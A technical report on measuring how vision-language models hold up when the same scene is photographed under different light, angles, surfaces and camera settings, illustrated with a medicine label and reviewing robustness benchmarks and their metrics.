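# Testing the robustness of vision-language systems in the physical world: protocols, environments and metrics

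## What physical-world robustness means

Physical-world robustness is the extent to which a system that answers questions from camera images keeps giving correct answers when the scene stays the same and only the photograph changes, because the light is dimmer, the angle lower or the phone older. Most such systems now run on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers mostly test VLMs on stored image files, and a high score on those files is better evidence of how a model handles existing pictures than of how it will handle new ones that users take.

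*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into three parts. A visual encoder cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a "visual token". A connecting layer makes these tokens available to a language model. The language model writes the answer one word or word fragment at a time, computing the probability of each possible next fragment from the question, the answer so far and the visual tokens. It computes a likely next word even when the visual tokens lack the information the question asks for. For example, when the question is about the strength printed on a medicine label, "5 mg" is a plausible continuation of "the strength is" whether the image shows a sharp label, the frame is black, or there is no image.

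Blind people and people with low vision already use these systems for everyday tasks. Garg, Morgan and colleagues surveyed 86 of them who regularly use AI image description (*It's trained by non-disabled people*, 2025). About three quarters used AI at least weekly to identify packaged products. The phone apps Be My AI and Seeing AI were the most common tools, and 29% used Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The choice of glasses has grown since. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve representative models, most with a 12-megapixel camera and five released in 2026. Reading is a large part of the appeal. Meta's company announcement *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026) features a blind army veteran who reads restaurant menus with the glasses, and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh veterans with visual impairments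 offered a measure of independence* (2026) opens with an 87-year-old learner whose one pressing question was about reading.

Vision-language-action models extend a VLM so that it produces movements for a robot. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) finds that their performance drops when the camera's viewpoint shifts. A comparable task for a self-driving car is reading a road sign in snow. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) works through that example, but for an ordinary sign classifier rather than a VLM.

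### A definition, with a medicine label

Suppose someone photographs a box of tablets labelled "5 mg" once on a bright desk and once beside the bed at night, and each time asks a vision-language system what strength the medicine is. The right answer is the same because the label hasn't changed, but the images differ because of the steps between the label and the image file. Drenkow and colleagues describe these steps as follows. The object sits in surroundings that include lighting, weather and other things in the way; a sensor with its own noise, lens and position records the scene; and a processing step such as JPEG compression may alter the result. In this report, a system is robust if it answers "5 mg" from both photographs.

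As a probability:

R = P( f(x, q) = y )

- **q** is the question and **y** its right answer. The answer belongs to the scene, here the box and its label, and no photograph can change it.
- **k**, which does its work behind the formula, is a test condition: one setting of light, viewpoint, surface, layout and camera.
- **x** is a capture, meaning one photograph or frame of the scene under condition k. Two captures under the same condition still differ slightly, because hands shake and sensors add noise.
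- **f** is the system under test, and f(x, q) is its answer. The equals sign stands for sameness of meaning, so "five milligrams" counts. A long description of the box that never reaches the strength does not, and this is a live problem: Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture*, reports a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users lengthy answers in place of the specific information they needed.
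- **P** is the probability of a right answer when the tester picks a scene and its question at random from the set of interest, picks a condition at random from a chosen mix, and takes a capture.

R depends heavily on the chosen mix of conditions. Suppose a system is right in 99% of desk captures and 70% of bedside captures. R is about 96% if nine photographs in ten come from the desk, but under 85% if half come from the bedside. The system is the same in both cases, so a value of R means very little without its mix of conditions.

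*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, defines the term without averaging. A target (here, the rate of right answers) is robust to a modifier (the conditions of capture) if no change in the modifier within a stated domain moves the target by more than a stated tolerance. If the tolerance is a drop of five percentage points from the rate at the desk, the system above fails at the bedside, however rarely anyone takes photographs there. This definition is better for safety decisions, whereas an average is closer to what a user experiences over a year. An average can also hide which conditions cause failures. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) tests robots under five lighting conditions and gives one success rate per task over 25 trials, five for each light. Two tasks suffered in particular because coloured light changed the look of the blocks the robot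 had to find, but a pooled rate cannot show which light caused the failures.

The probability form originated in work on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into fixed categories. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) proposed measuring a classifier's average accuracy over common corruptions, with each corruption weighted by roughly how often it occurs. In their notation, the classifier receives c(x), where x is a clean image and c is a digital corruption, a change such as blur, noise or darkening that software applies to a finished file. The night photograph at the bedside is a new capture of the scene, not an altered copy of a clean file, and the print may be lost before any file exists.

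Several definitions in this literature also omit correctness. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines robustness as the probability that a model's output stays unchanged when its input varies at random within a small distance of the original, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses the same form. A system that answers "50 mg" to every photograph of the label is perfectly robust by that measure. Consistency is worth measuring, but it cannot replace correctness when someone is about to take a tablet. The "small distance" also transfers badly to the physical world, because it is based on differences between pixel values. The night photograph differs from the desk photograph at almost every pixel but has the same right answer, while changing a few dozen pixels in the right place can turn a 5 into a 50, which changes the right answer.

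### Properties that are easy to confuse with it

Most test scores measure accuracy on clear images. Garg and colleagues tested four VLMs on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model, GPT-4.1, correctly identified 98% of products in photographs without quality problems and 75% in photographs with blur, bad framing, rotation or similar faults. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may well do better, but nobody could have predicted the 75% from the 98%. How much of that drop counts as a failure of robustness depends on whether people could still identify the products. Sighted people can do so in the paper's example pictures, where all four models fell short.

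Recognising unfamiliar kinds of object is a separate ability from robustness. Drenkow and colleagues illustrate the difference with their road signs. If a car is taken to another country, the signs have new symbols and languages, which they call a distribution shift. Snow on a familiar sign is a rare event in the same world, and they use "robustness" to mean coping with such events. Freiesleben and Grote draw the line differently, counting different room lighting and new cameras among "natural distribution shifts". The terms hardly matter as long as testers separate failures caused by unfamiliar content from those caused by viewing conditions. For the medicine label, they can do this by repeating the test at the bright desk. If the system also fails there, perhaps because it has never learned the script on the box, the night-time light is not the cause.

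Resistance to deliberate manipulation concerns the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe it as a classifier's accuracy after the most damaging small change tailored to it. Zhao distinguishes between whether any nearby input makes the model fail and what proportion of nearby inputs do. The proportion is the relevant figure for ordinary use, because conditions such as dim lighting are not chosen to fool the model. Results on one property are also a poor guide to the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made a classifier substantially more robust to common, unplanned changes.

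### When nobody could read the label

The night photograph in the example will often not show the label well enough to read, although we have assumed so far that it does. In *Challenges for Blind and Vision Impaired Users*, Davis, Xie and Gurari (2019) examined 265 photographs of medicine packages that people had sent to VizWiz, a phone app that passed visual questions to human workers. Only 46% were legible, and 6% contained complete information. A wrong or missing answer at the bedside can therefore result from the photograph as well as from the system reading it.

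**The label is legible and the system misreads it.** Anyone who looks at the photograph sees "5 mg", but the system answers "50 mg". The information survived the lighting, lens and compression, and the system then lost it. This is a plain and realistic failure of robustness. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study of 20 blind and low-vision people using an app built on GPT-4o, by now an old model. Of the app's answers to their questions, 22.2% were incorrect, though this figure does not separate misreadings from guesses at unreadable text. The errors included medicine doses, such as 100 mg in place of 200 mg. Participants nonetheless rated the app as trustworthy. *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, a systematic review, links identification errors to mistakes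 in giving medicines and to adverse drug events.

**The label is illegible and the system reports this.** The owner still does not know the dose, which is a nuisance and sometimes worse. But no one could have read "5 mg" in that photograph, and the reply is true and usefully suggests turning on a light and trying again. Any fault lies with the capture. Freiesleben and Grote describe a similar case from Thailand, where an eye-screening model that had matched specialists during development could not grade many images taken in poor light. Whether the model was at fault depends on whether a specialist could have graded the same images.

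**The label is illegible and the system guesses.** It answers "5 mg" or "50 mg" with nothing in the picture to support either. This may be the most dangerous behaviour of all, but it is a different kind of fault, because the system fails to detect or report that the evidence is missing. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) treats the decision whether to answer as a separate subject that complements the study of invented content. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) traces the guessing to strong language priors and to training that rewards an answer whether or not the image supports one. Models differ enormously in how often they decline to answer. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), a test of whether VLMs combine several views of a scene, put its questions to four models with no image at all. Three never declined, while the fourth, Gemma-4-31B, declined 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations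 but only 21 of 700 about counting, so how often a model declines can also depend on the type of question.

A test that ignores these differences can rank systems the wrong way round. Imagine 100 bedside captures, 60 of them legible, and two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 60 legible captures | 54 | 48 |
| Behaviour on the 40 illegible captures | declines every time | always guesses, 12 right by luck |
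| Right answers out of all 100 | 54% | 60% |
| Right answers out of the 60 legible | 90% | 80% |

A system can guess a dose correctly because some strengths are common. System B has the higher raw count of correct answers, although System A reads text more accurately and never makes up a number.

The remedy is to settle, before scoring anything, which captures are answerable, meaning that people can still answer the question from them. (Testers establish this by showing the captures to people, a procedure with difficulties of its own.) The definition then becomes:

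R = P( f(x, q) = y | A(x, q) = 1 )

The vertical bar means "given that", and A(x, q) equals 1 if capture x is answerable for question q, and 0 otherwise. Under this definition, a system that declines to read a legible label rightly loses the point, because the dose was readable. A system may decline for reasons unrelated to light. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app abstained on 10.8% of requests. Some of those abstentions involved names and addresses on letters, which the app withheld from some participants but read aloud to others.

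Whether a photograph is answerable depends on the question. A photograph taken at night may show the brand name in large type but not the strength in small type, so it can answer "Which medicine is this?" but not "What strength is it?". Davis and colleagues' figures support this, since far more of their photographs were legible than complete. The human standard is also partly a convention. Software can brighten an almost black image and recover print that a person glancing at a phone would miss, so a system may sometimes be right, and not by luck, about a photograph that people have marked unanswerable. Such answers fall outside R. A tester who cares about them can let the human readers brighten and enlarge the picture too.

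Because R excludes unanswerable captures, it can be high even when few photographs give the owner an answer. If only 10 of 100 bedside captures are legible and the system reads 9 of them, R at the bedside is 90%, but the owner has learned the dose from only 9 of the 100 photographs. A report therefore has to give the share of answerable captures under each condition alongside R.

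## Light, viewpoint, surfaces and camera settings as test conditions

"Beside the bed at night" is too vague a test condition for another tester to reproduce. If the system starts misreading the medicine label, the cause could be a dim lamp, a glossy box, a slow shutter or all three. To separate these causes, testers need to know how, and by how much, each one affects the photograph.

### From the lamp to the image file

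The lamp determines how much light reaches the label, from which side and in what colours. In white light, "5 mg" printed in red ink on a white card box looks darker than the card because the ink absorbs green and blue. Under a deep red lamp, the ink and card both reflect most of the light, so the "5 mg" is almost invisible however bright the lamp is.

Print on a cardboard box is visible because the card sends more light to the lens than the ink does, say 80 units against 5. If the box has a glossy coating and a lamp's reflection falls on the label, the coating may add 1,000 units to both, which reduces the ratio between card and ink from 16 to about 1.07.

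The lens turns this light into an image. Only objects near the focus distance come out sharp, and the range of distances that look acceptably sharp is called the depth of field. A lens also delivers less light to the edges of the sensor than to the centre. Phones compensate by amplifying the signal from the edges, according to *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey of how phone cameras work.

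Each pixel of the sensor collects photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. This variation, called shot noise, is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. The electronics add more noise. A pixel can also fill up, after which all brighter tones are recorded as the same white, which is called clipping. Phones are prone to both noise and clipping because their sensors are small, roughly 5 by 4 mm against 36 by 24 mm in a full-frame camera. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so software has to estimate its other two colour values from neighbouring pixels.

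The phone's software then corrects the tint of the lamp, compresses the range of tones, removes noise and saves a JPEG file. Heavy noise removal can blur fine detail, such as the small print on a medicine box. The file usually has only 256 levels per colour, and a dark picture uses few of them. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025), a test of VLMs in dark rooms, measures darkening in stops, each of which halves the light. After 7.5 stops, its formula leaves the whole picture with about 25 of the 256 levels.

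Software that brightens an image can't recover information lost in these steps. Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *E-VLA*, had a robot arm pick up objects in dim light, using a camera with fixed gain and a fixed exposure of 10 milliseconds. At 30 lux the robot succeeded 35% of the time, and the best brightening program raised this to 80%. At 20 lux it never succeeded, and no brightening program got it above 10%. A larger model also scored 0% at 20 lux. With an additional sensor that registers changes in brightness, the robot succeeded 90% of the time at 20 lux, so the scene still contained enough information for the task, but the ordinary image had lost it.

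### The rendering equation and the missing camera

Computer graphics has a formula for the journey from lamp to lens, the rendering equation of 1986. For a surface that emits no light of its own, it is:

L_o(p, ω_o) = ∫ f_r(p, ω_i, ω_o) · L_i(p, ω_i) · max(0, ω_i · n) dω_i

- **L_o(p, ω_o)** is the light that leaves point p on the surface in direction ω_o, here towards the camera.
- **L_i(p, ω_i)** is the light that arrives at p from direction ω_i.
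- **f_r** describes the material: how strongly it sends light from ω_i on towards ω_o. For matt card it is nearly the same in all directions, while for foil it has a sharp peak at the mirror angle.
- **max(0, ω_i · n)** accounts for slant, with n the direction perpendicular to the surface. Light arriving 60 degrees off the perpendicular counts half, and light from behind counts nothing.
- **∫ … dω_i** adds up the contributions from all directions in front of the surface.

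The label's brightness at any point is the sum of all the light arriving there, weighted by the angle at which it arrives and by how much of it the material reflects towards the camera. A phone screen or an illuminated sign also emits light, which is added to this sum.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, simplify this to

I = F(material, viewpoint, lighting, geometry)

where I is the image. Material corresponds to f_r, viewpoint to ω_o, lighting to L_i, and geometry to the position p and orientation n of each surface. They note that the equation is not a complete camera model. Indeed, it has no shutter, focus, noise or compression, so two photographs can agree on all four factors while one is sharp and the other an unreadable smear. For tests with a real camera, a fifth factor is necessary:

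I = F(material, viewpoint, lighting, geometry, camera)

The factors also interact. Because f_r depends on both the lighting and viewing directions, moving the camera sideways can shift the lamp's reflection onto the "5 mg" printed on a glossy box. A tester who meant to vary only the viewpoint then also changes the glare. On matt card, the same movement changes little besides the viewing angle.

### Quantities to set and record

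| Factor | Quantity | Unit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Illuminance | lux | Light falling on the object |
| | Colour temperature | kelvin | About 2,700 for a warm bulb, 6,500 for daylight |
| | Direction | degrees | Position of the lamp around and above the object |
| Viewpoint | Azimuth | degrees | Position of the camera around the object |
| | Elevation | degrees | Height of the camera above or below the object's level |
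| | Roll | degrees | Rotation of the camera about its line of sight |
| | Distance | cm | From lens to object |
| | Share of the frame | % | Part of the image area that the object fills |
| Material | Reflectance, gloss | %, gloss units | How much light the surface returns, and how mirror-like it is |
| Geometry | Hidden share | % | Part of the object behind something else |
| Camera | Shutter time | seconds | How long the sensor collects light |
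| | Aperture | f-number | Focal length divided by the width of the lens opening |
| | Sensitivity | ISO | Amplification of the signal |
| | Focus | cm | Distance at which the image is sharpest |
| | White balance | kelvin | Lamp colour that the software corrects for |

Testing three values for each of ten properties of the light, viewpoint, surfaces and camera would give 59,049 combinations, so testers have to choose which properties to vary. They can still record the values of the others.

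An illuminance value in lux means little unless we know where it was measured. Zhai and colleagues held the meter at the camera, whereas Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026), in *3L-D*, calibrated the light falling on the scene. If a bedside lamp lights the box while the phone is in shadow, the two methods could give very different values. For reading a label, the light falling on the label is the more useful measurement.

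A lux value also leaves out the spectrum, since it weights light by the sensitivity of the human eye. Rueff and colleagues therefore used a spectrometer as well as a light meter to reproduce five levels of night light, from about 1 lux under a full moon down to 0.0001 lux under a moonless, cloudy sky. A lit living room has very roughly 100 to 300 lux. Natural night light is rich in near-infrared, which some sensors can detect but the eye cannot. They argue that shortening the exposure of a daytime scene imitates night poorly, because the spectrum is still daylight's and the noise differs. The infrared matters most for night-vision cameras, as ordinary phones filter out most of it. But two household lamps of equal lux can also differ in colour, as the red ink showed.

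Illuminance alone does not determine how bright a photograph will be. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, 200 lux gave an average pixel value of only about 60 out of 255, because the camera's gain was low. Many phones would take a usable picture at the 20 lux where the robot always failed. A result such as "works down to 30 lux" therefore describes a model together with a camera and its settings.

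Viewing distance matters mainly because it changes how many pixels cover the print. A 12-megapixel phone with a typical main lens, equivalent to 26 mm on a full-frame camera, takes images 4,000 pixels wide. At 30 cm, that width covers about 40 cm, or 10 pixels per millimetre, so letters 2 mm high are 20 pixels high. At one metre, the same letters are only 6 pixels high. Turning the label 60 degrees away from the camera also halves their width.

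*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) measured such effects on 26 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It used rendered scenes of solar installation and car repair, where the camera's position is known exactly. The models were more successful at reading a 17-character vehicle number when there were more pixels per row of text (rank correlation 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match in order). They were less successful at reading a shorter number on the same board as the board turned away from the camera (−0.51).

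Camera roll caused a less obvious error. Perrault and colleagues asked 26 models whether a tape measure was leaning relative to a solar panel. When the tape was within 5 degrees of upright, the models called it tilted 75% of the time. In 23 of them, the error became more common as the camera rolled, apparently because they used the edges of the image as the reference. A tester who records only the camera's distance and direction would miss this effect.

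Camera settings are often the easiest to obtain, because most cameras write them into the image file as Exif metadata. In *CameraBench*, Fang and Chen (2025) asked VLMs to infer settings from photographs and took the correct answers from this metadata. Most of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored close to chance when two options differed in a single setting, such as exposure time. The task is hard in principle, since a dark picture can come from a dim room or a fast shutter. Some apps strip the metadata before sending a picture, so testers should save the original file.

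### Equal brightness, different photographs

Exposure shows why a record of brightness alone is not enough. The light that each part of the sensor collects is proportional to

E · t / N²

where E is the illuminance of the scene, t the shutter time and N the f-number. N is squared because the area of the lens opening matters, and a larger f-number means a smaller opening. Consider a camera with shutter times from 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second, apertures from f/5 to f/16 and sensitivities from ISO 250 to 16000. These are the extremes of a grid of settings that *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) used with a real camera.

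- **Shutter time:** 1/4 s is 250 times as long as 1/1000 s, and log₂ 250 ≈ 8.0 stops.
- **Aperture:** (16/5)² = 10.24, and log₂ 10.24 ≈ 3.4 stops.
- **Light collected:** the two together give a factor of 2,560, or about 11.3 stops (11.4 if one adds the rounded figures).
- **Sensitivity:** 16000/250 = 64, which is exactly 6 stops.

The 6 stops of sensitivity differ from the other 11.3 because raising the ISO amplifies both signal and noise without collecting more light. Brightness in the file therefore depends on t · ISO / N², and very different settings can produce nearly the same value. The three combinations of settings in the table below are within about half a stop of one another. The last column assumes that an unsteady hand makes the print drift across the image at 200 pixels per second.

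| Settings | Relative light collected | Depth of field | Drift during exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 s, f/16, ISO 250 | 79 | Deepest | 50 pixels |
| 1/60 s, f/5, ISO 250 | 54 | Shallowest | 3 pixels |
| 1/1000 s, f/9, ISO 16000 | 1 | In between | 0.2 pixels |

At 1/4 s, letters 20 pixels high smear over more than twice their own height and become unreadable. At 1/1000 s they hardly blur, but shot noise is seven to nine times as strong relative to the signal, because it shrinks only with the square root of the light. The middle setting is a fair compromise if the label faces the camera squarely, though at f/5 one end of a slanted label may be out of focus. With the camera on a tripod, the 1/4 s setting would probably be the best of the three, so no single order of difficulty holds for all scenes.

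Experiments confirm that blur and noise matter separately from brightness. Zhai and colleagues increased blur by lengthening the exposure while adjusting the light. The robot's success at picking and placing objects fell from 100% at 100 milliseconds to 40% at 300 and 0% at 1,000. The model had not been trained on blurred images, however, and each test used only ten object positions. Park and colleagues darkened the same pictures by the same number of stops with and without simulated sensor noise, and VLMs did worse with the noise. A description of a test condition that gives only the change in brightness, such as "four stops darker", is therefore incomplete.

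Most phones have a fixed aperture, so auto exposure can adjust only shutter time and sensitivity. Many also take a burst of frames and merge them, for instance five 60-millisecond exposures instead of one 300-millisecond exposure. Averaging four frames halves the noise when nothing moves, but merging can leave ghost images along the edges of moving objects. A single shutter time does not fully describe a merged photograph, so the phone model, camera app and shooting mode also belong in the record.

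### RoboStressBench

The most systematic attempt to organise tests of VLMs by these physical factors is RoboStressBench. Wu and colleagues use the term "physical visual stress" for plausible conditions that make the relevant evidence harder to see while leaving the meaning of the scene unchanged. They distinguish 16 types:

| Factor | Types of stress | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Dark absorbing surface, low contrast with background, complex texture, transparency, mirror-like reflection | 2,785 |
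| Viewpoint | Extreme angle, object partly out of frame, object small in frame | 1,292 |
| Lighting | Overexposure of the whole image or of part of it, underexposure of the whole or of part | 1,753 |
| Geometry | Occlusion, deformed soft object, stacked objects, clutter | 3,327 |

The benchmark contains 7,183 examples. The last column adds up to more than that because one picture can have several labels. Annotators selected 2,927 examples from existing datasets, image-editing models produced 2,596, and the other 1,660 are additional real photographs from the internet or the team's cameras. Some tasks ask a model to point at an object, draw a box around it or mark a free spot where something could be put. Others are multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, the state of objects and what a robot should do next.

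Among 16 models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored highest at 58.1%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 46.2% and Gemini-3.1 at 44.8%. Newer models have since replaced all three. The limit of 64 tokens (word fragments) per answer may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length before they reply.

The effect of each factor depended on the task. Difficult geometry generally did the most harm to locating objects, finding free spots and judging spatial relations, as might be expected when objects hide or touch one another. In planning, several models performed fairly well with difficult geometry but worse with difficult materials or viewpoints. Lighting noticeably reduced some models' performance on questions about the state of objects.

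These comparisons are suggestive, but they don't isolate causes. The best model scored 27% on stacked objects and 71% on local overexposure, but the two conditions used different pictures and questions. It also scored 79% on spatial questions and only 42.5% on locating a target, so a category with many locating tasks will look hard whatever stress it tests. Comparing factors within one task, as Wu and colleagues do, removes part of this problem, though the pictures still differ.

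The 16 types are also verbal labels without measurements. The scheme does not specify "extreme angle" in degrees or "underexposure" in lux, so another team could not physically reproduce these conditions. Because it leaves out the camera, it has no category for motion blur, missed focus, sensor noise or wrong white balance.

### A tiny drop from a low start

One part of RoboStressBench does hold the scene and question constant. Wu and colleagues compared accuracy on ordinary pictures with accuracy on stressed versions of the same pictures:

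| Model family | Drop in points | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on stressed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.1 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Molmo2 | 0.7 | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.5 | 51.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 16.8 | 53.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.6 | 24.1 | 64.3% | 40.1% |

Qwen3.6 gave four times as many right answers under stress as InternVL3.5, although its accuracy dropped the most of any family and InternVL3.5's dropped the least. InternVL3.5 had already failed on nine out of ten ordinary pictures, so its accuracy could not fall much further, and its small drop does not show that it is more robust.

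InternVL3.5's low starting score may have little to do with vision. The models may simply be bad at giving coordinates in the required form. For tasks that require a box, the main score counts an answer only if the model's box and the correct one overlap on at least 95% of the area they cover together. A box 100 pixels square fails if it is 3 pixels off to one side. Across the whole benchmark, the three InternVL3.5 models passed this test at most 0.5% of the time. Even with the threshold at 50%, they passed between 8% and 28% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for the Qwen models. If the paired pictures include many box tasks, near-zero scores on those tasks would lower InternVL3.5's results whatever the lighting.

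The example also shows a gap in Freiesleben and Grote's tolerance definition. With a tolerance of five percentage points, InternVL3.5 passes and Qwen3.6 fails. The definition needs a minimum starting accuracy, clearly above chance. Testers can also take only the questions a model answered correctly on the ordinary picture and count how many it still answers correctly under stress.

Wu and colleagues made the stressed versions by editing the original photographs with two models, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Qwen-Image-Edit, instead of taking new ones. One instruction, for example, asked for stronger light from the upper right and a concentrated overexposed patch. Annotators checked that the stress was visible and the question still valid, and corrected the answers where necessary. However, the edits have no value in lux or stops, and even Qwen3.6's drop of 24 points does not measure the effect of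 a real change in light or camera. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that editing can introduce artefacts, and these could account for some of the drop.

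## Tests with edited photographs and rendered scenes

Edited photographs and rendered scenes give testers exact numbers for the test conditions, unlike the AI edits that Wu and colleagues used, and neither method requires testers to use a camera. To edit a photograph, software applies a formula to a finished image file, for example to halve every pixel value. To render a scene, software computes the picture from a three-dimensional model of objects, lamps and a virtual camera.

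Editing a photograph keeps the scene, question, framing and original exposure exactly the same, which no photographer can do across two shots. Anyone with the same file, formula and random seed can reproduce the result at almost no cost. But the edit is made after the photograph is taken, so the method leaves out how the camera would have responded to different light.

Rendering also lets the tester control the lighting, the objects and the lens. The tester can turn a label by exactly 10 degrees, and knows the right answer because they built the scene. But the images leave out anything nobody modelled, such as a fingerprint on the lens or the phone maker's noise-removal software.

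### ImageNet-C and the arithmetic of damage

Graded digital corruptions became a standard tool with ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the corruptions imitate the effects of a physical cause, such as low light (Gaussian noise), a moving camera (motion blur) or ice crystals on a lens or window (frost).

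Some corruptions are harder than others, so they compared each classifier with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

CE = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + … + A₅)

Here CE is the corruption error, E₁ to E₅ are the classifier's error rates at the five strengths, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. Suppose a newer classifier gets 24% of clear images wrong, and 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of foggy ones. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clear images wrong, and 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of foggy ones. The newer classifier's corruption error is 250/350, or 71%. Subtracting each classifier's clean error at each strength gives 130/132.5, or 98%. Fog therefore raises both classifiers' error rates by almost the same amount, and the 71% overstates the gain in robustness.

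Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real classifiers. ResNet-50's average corruption error was 76.7% of AlexNet's, but 105.0% after subtracting each model's error on clean images. Most of ResNet-50's apparent robustness came from its higher accuracy on clean images.

The corruptions themselves often take only a line or two of arithmetic. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, include gamma darkening, which in its usual form is

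v′ = 255 · (v/255)^γ

where v is a pixel value from 0 to 255 and γ sets the strength. Their medium setting is γ = 2.0. Another of their alterations adds a random number to each pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 15 of the 256 levels. They apply the two separately, but a tester could combine them as a crude imitation of a photograph in dim light.

Park and colleagues start from the light instead. Pixel values are not proportional to light: they follow roughly its 1/2.2 power. Their formula undoes this encoding, divides the light by two for each stop, and encodes the result again. For two stops this amounts to v′ = v · 2^(−2/2.2), or about 0.53v. The two formulas give quite different pictures of a medicine label:

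| Part of the picture | Original value | Gamma 2.0 | Two stops less light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare on the coating | 255 | 255 | 136 |
| White card | 200 | 157 | 107 |
| Ink | 50 | 10 | 27 |
| Card minus ink | 150 | 147 | 80 |

Gamma darkening keeps the print almost as distinct as before and leaves the glare at full white. Once the noise is added, the brightness gap between card and ink is nearly ten times the noise in the gamma-darkened image, but only about five times the noise in the image darkened by two stops. Readers can therefore tell little about how difficult a "darkened" image is without the formula used to darken it. The added noise is also equally strong in card and ink, whereas real shot noise depends on the light each pixel collects.

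### What a finished file has lost

In the glossy box example, with the lamp's reflection on the label, the card sends 1,080 units of light to the lens and the ink sends 1,005. If a pixel can hold only 500 units, the camera records both as 255. An edit that darkens the photograph by two stops turns both values into 136, leaving a plain grey patch with no print. A new photograph taken at a quarter of the shutter time would collect 270 and 251 units, which the same encoding stores as 193 and 187. The print would be faint, but software could raise the contrast enough to make it readable.

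An AI model can fill the white patch with something plausible, but it has to guess. *Robust-U1* (2026) presents a model that repairs damaged pictures before answering questions about them, and this model has had successes. But the paper also shows another model, BAGEL, making a wrong repair in an example about which way a vehicle is facing. A similar error in a picture of a medicine box could add a dose that was not on the original label.

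The two-stop formula also assumes that the camera's settings stay fixed in the dark. With a quarter of the light, most phones would lengthen the shutter time, raise the ISO or merge several frames, and some would fire the flash. The resulting image might be as bright as the daytime one but blurred, noisy or marked by glare from the flash. The edited image is darker but as sharp and clean as the original, so it is a fair model of what some robots' cameras would record but a poor model of a phone photograph.

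Editing can exactly reproduce damage that happens to an image file. For example, if an app shrinks and recompresses each photograph before sending it to the model, a tester can run the same code on stored photographs to produce the images the model would receive.

### VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues assembled 49 image alterations. Of these, 42 come in three strengths and seven, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off, giving 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings. The alterations cover noise, blur, weather, compression, warping, blocked areas, colour, resolution and overlays such as watermarks.

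The main comparison in *VLM-RobustBench* covers nine open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Two Qwen models that reason at length before answering bring the total to eleven. The paper's 2026 ICML version extends this to 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with the same main findings, though stronger models have appeared since.

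The questions are all multiple choice. A sample of 869 comes from MMBench, which is mostly about what a picture shows, and 532 come from MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level problems in subjects from medicine to music. When the models answered every question without its picture, their accuracy fell by 46.7 percentage points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so the MMBench results are far more informative about vision. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better on average with damaged pictures than with clean ones.

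The table gives drops in accuracy on MMBench, in percentage points, averaged over three models from each family:

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL: low, medium, high | InternVL3.5: low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement ("upsampling") | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6, 2.2, 5.1 | 3.3, 6.0, 12.4 |
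| JPEG compression | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |

Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass. Its mildest setting lowered scores across all nine models by 8.1 points, more than most other alterations did at full strength. Enlargement lowered one model's score by 34 points, while heavy JPEG compression, which visibly degrades the image, had almost no effect. Saxena and colleagues conclude that how bad an edit looks is a weak predictor of how hard it is for the models. They suggest that scores fall most when an edit moves pixels around, because the visual encoder has learned what the inside of each small square of the image normally looks like. This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

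The finding is strongest as a comparison between alterations. Within a single alteration on MMBench, strength predicts the drop fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.71. On MMMU-Pro the correlation is only 0.34, and in 56% of cases the drop shrinks at some point as the strength rises. Many of these reversals are probably due to chance, because most drops are small and a change of one question (0.19 points) is enough to count as a reversal.

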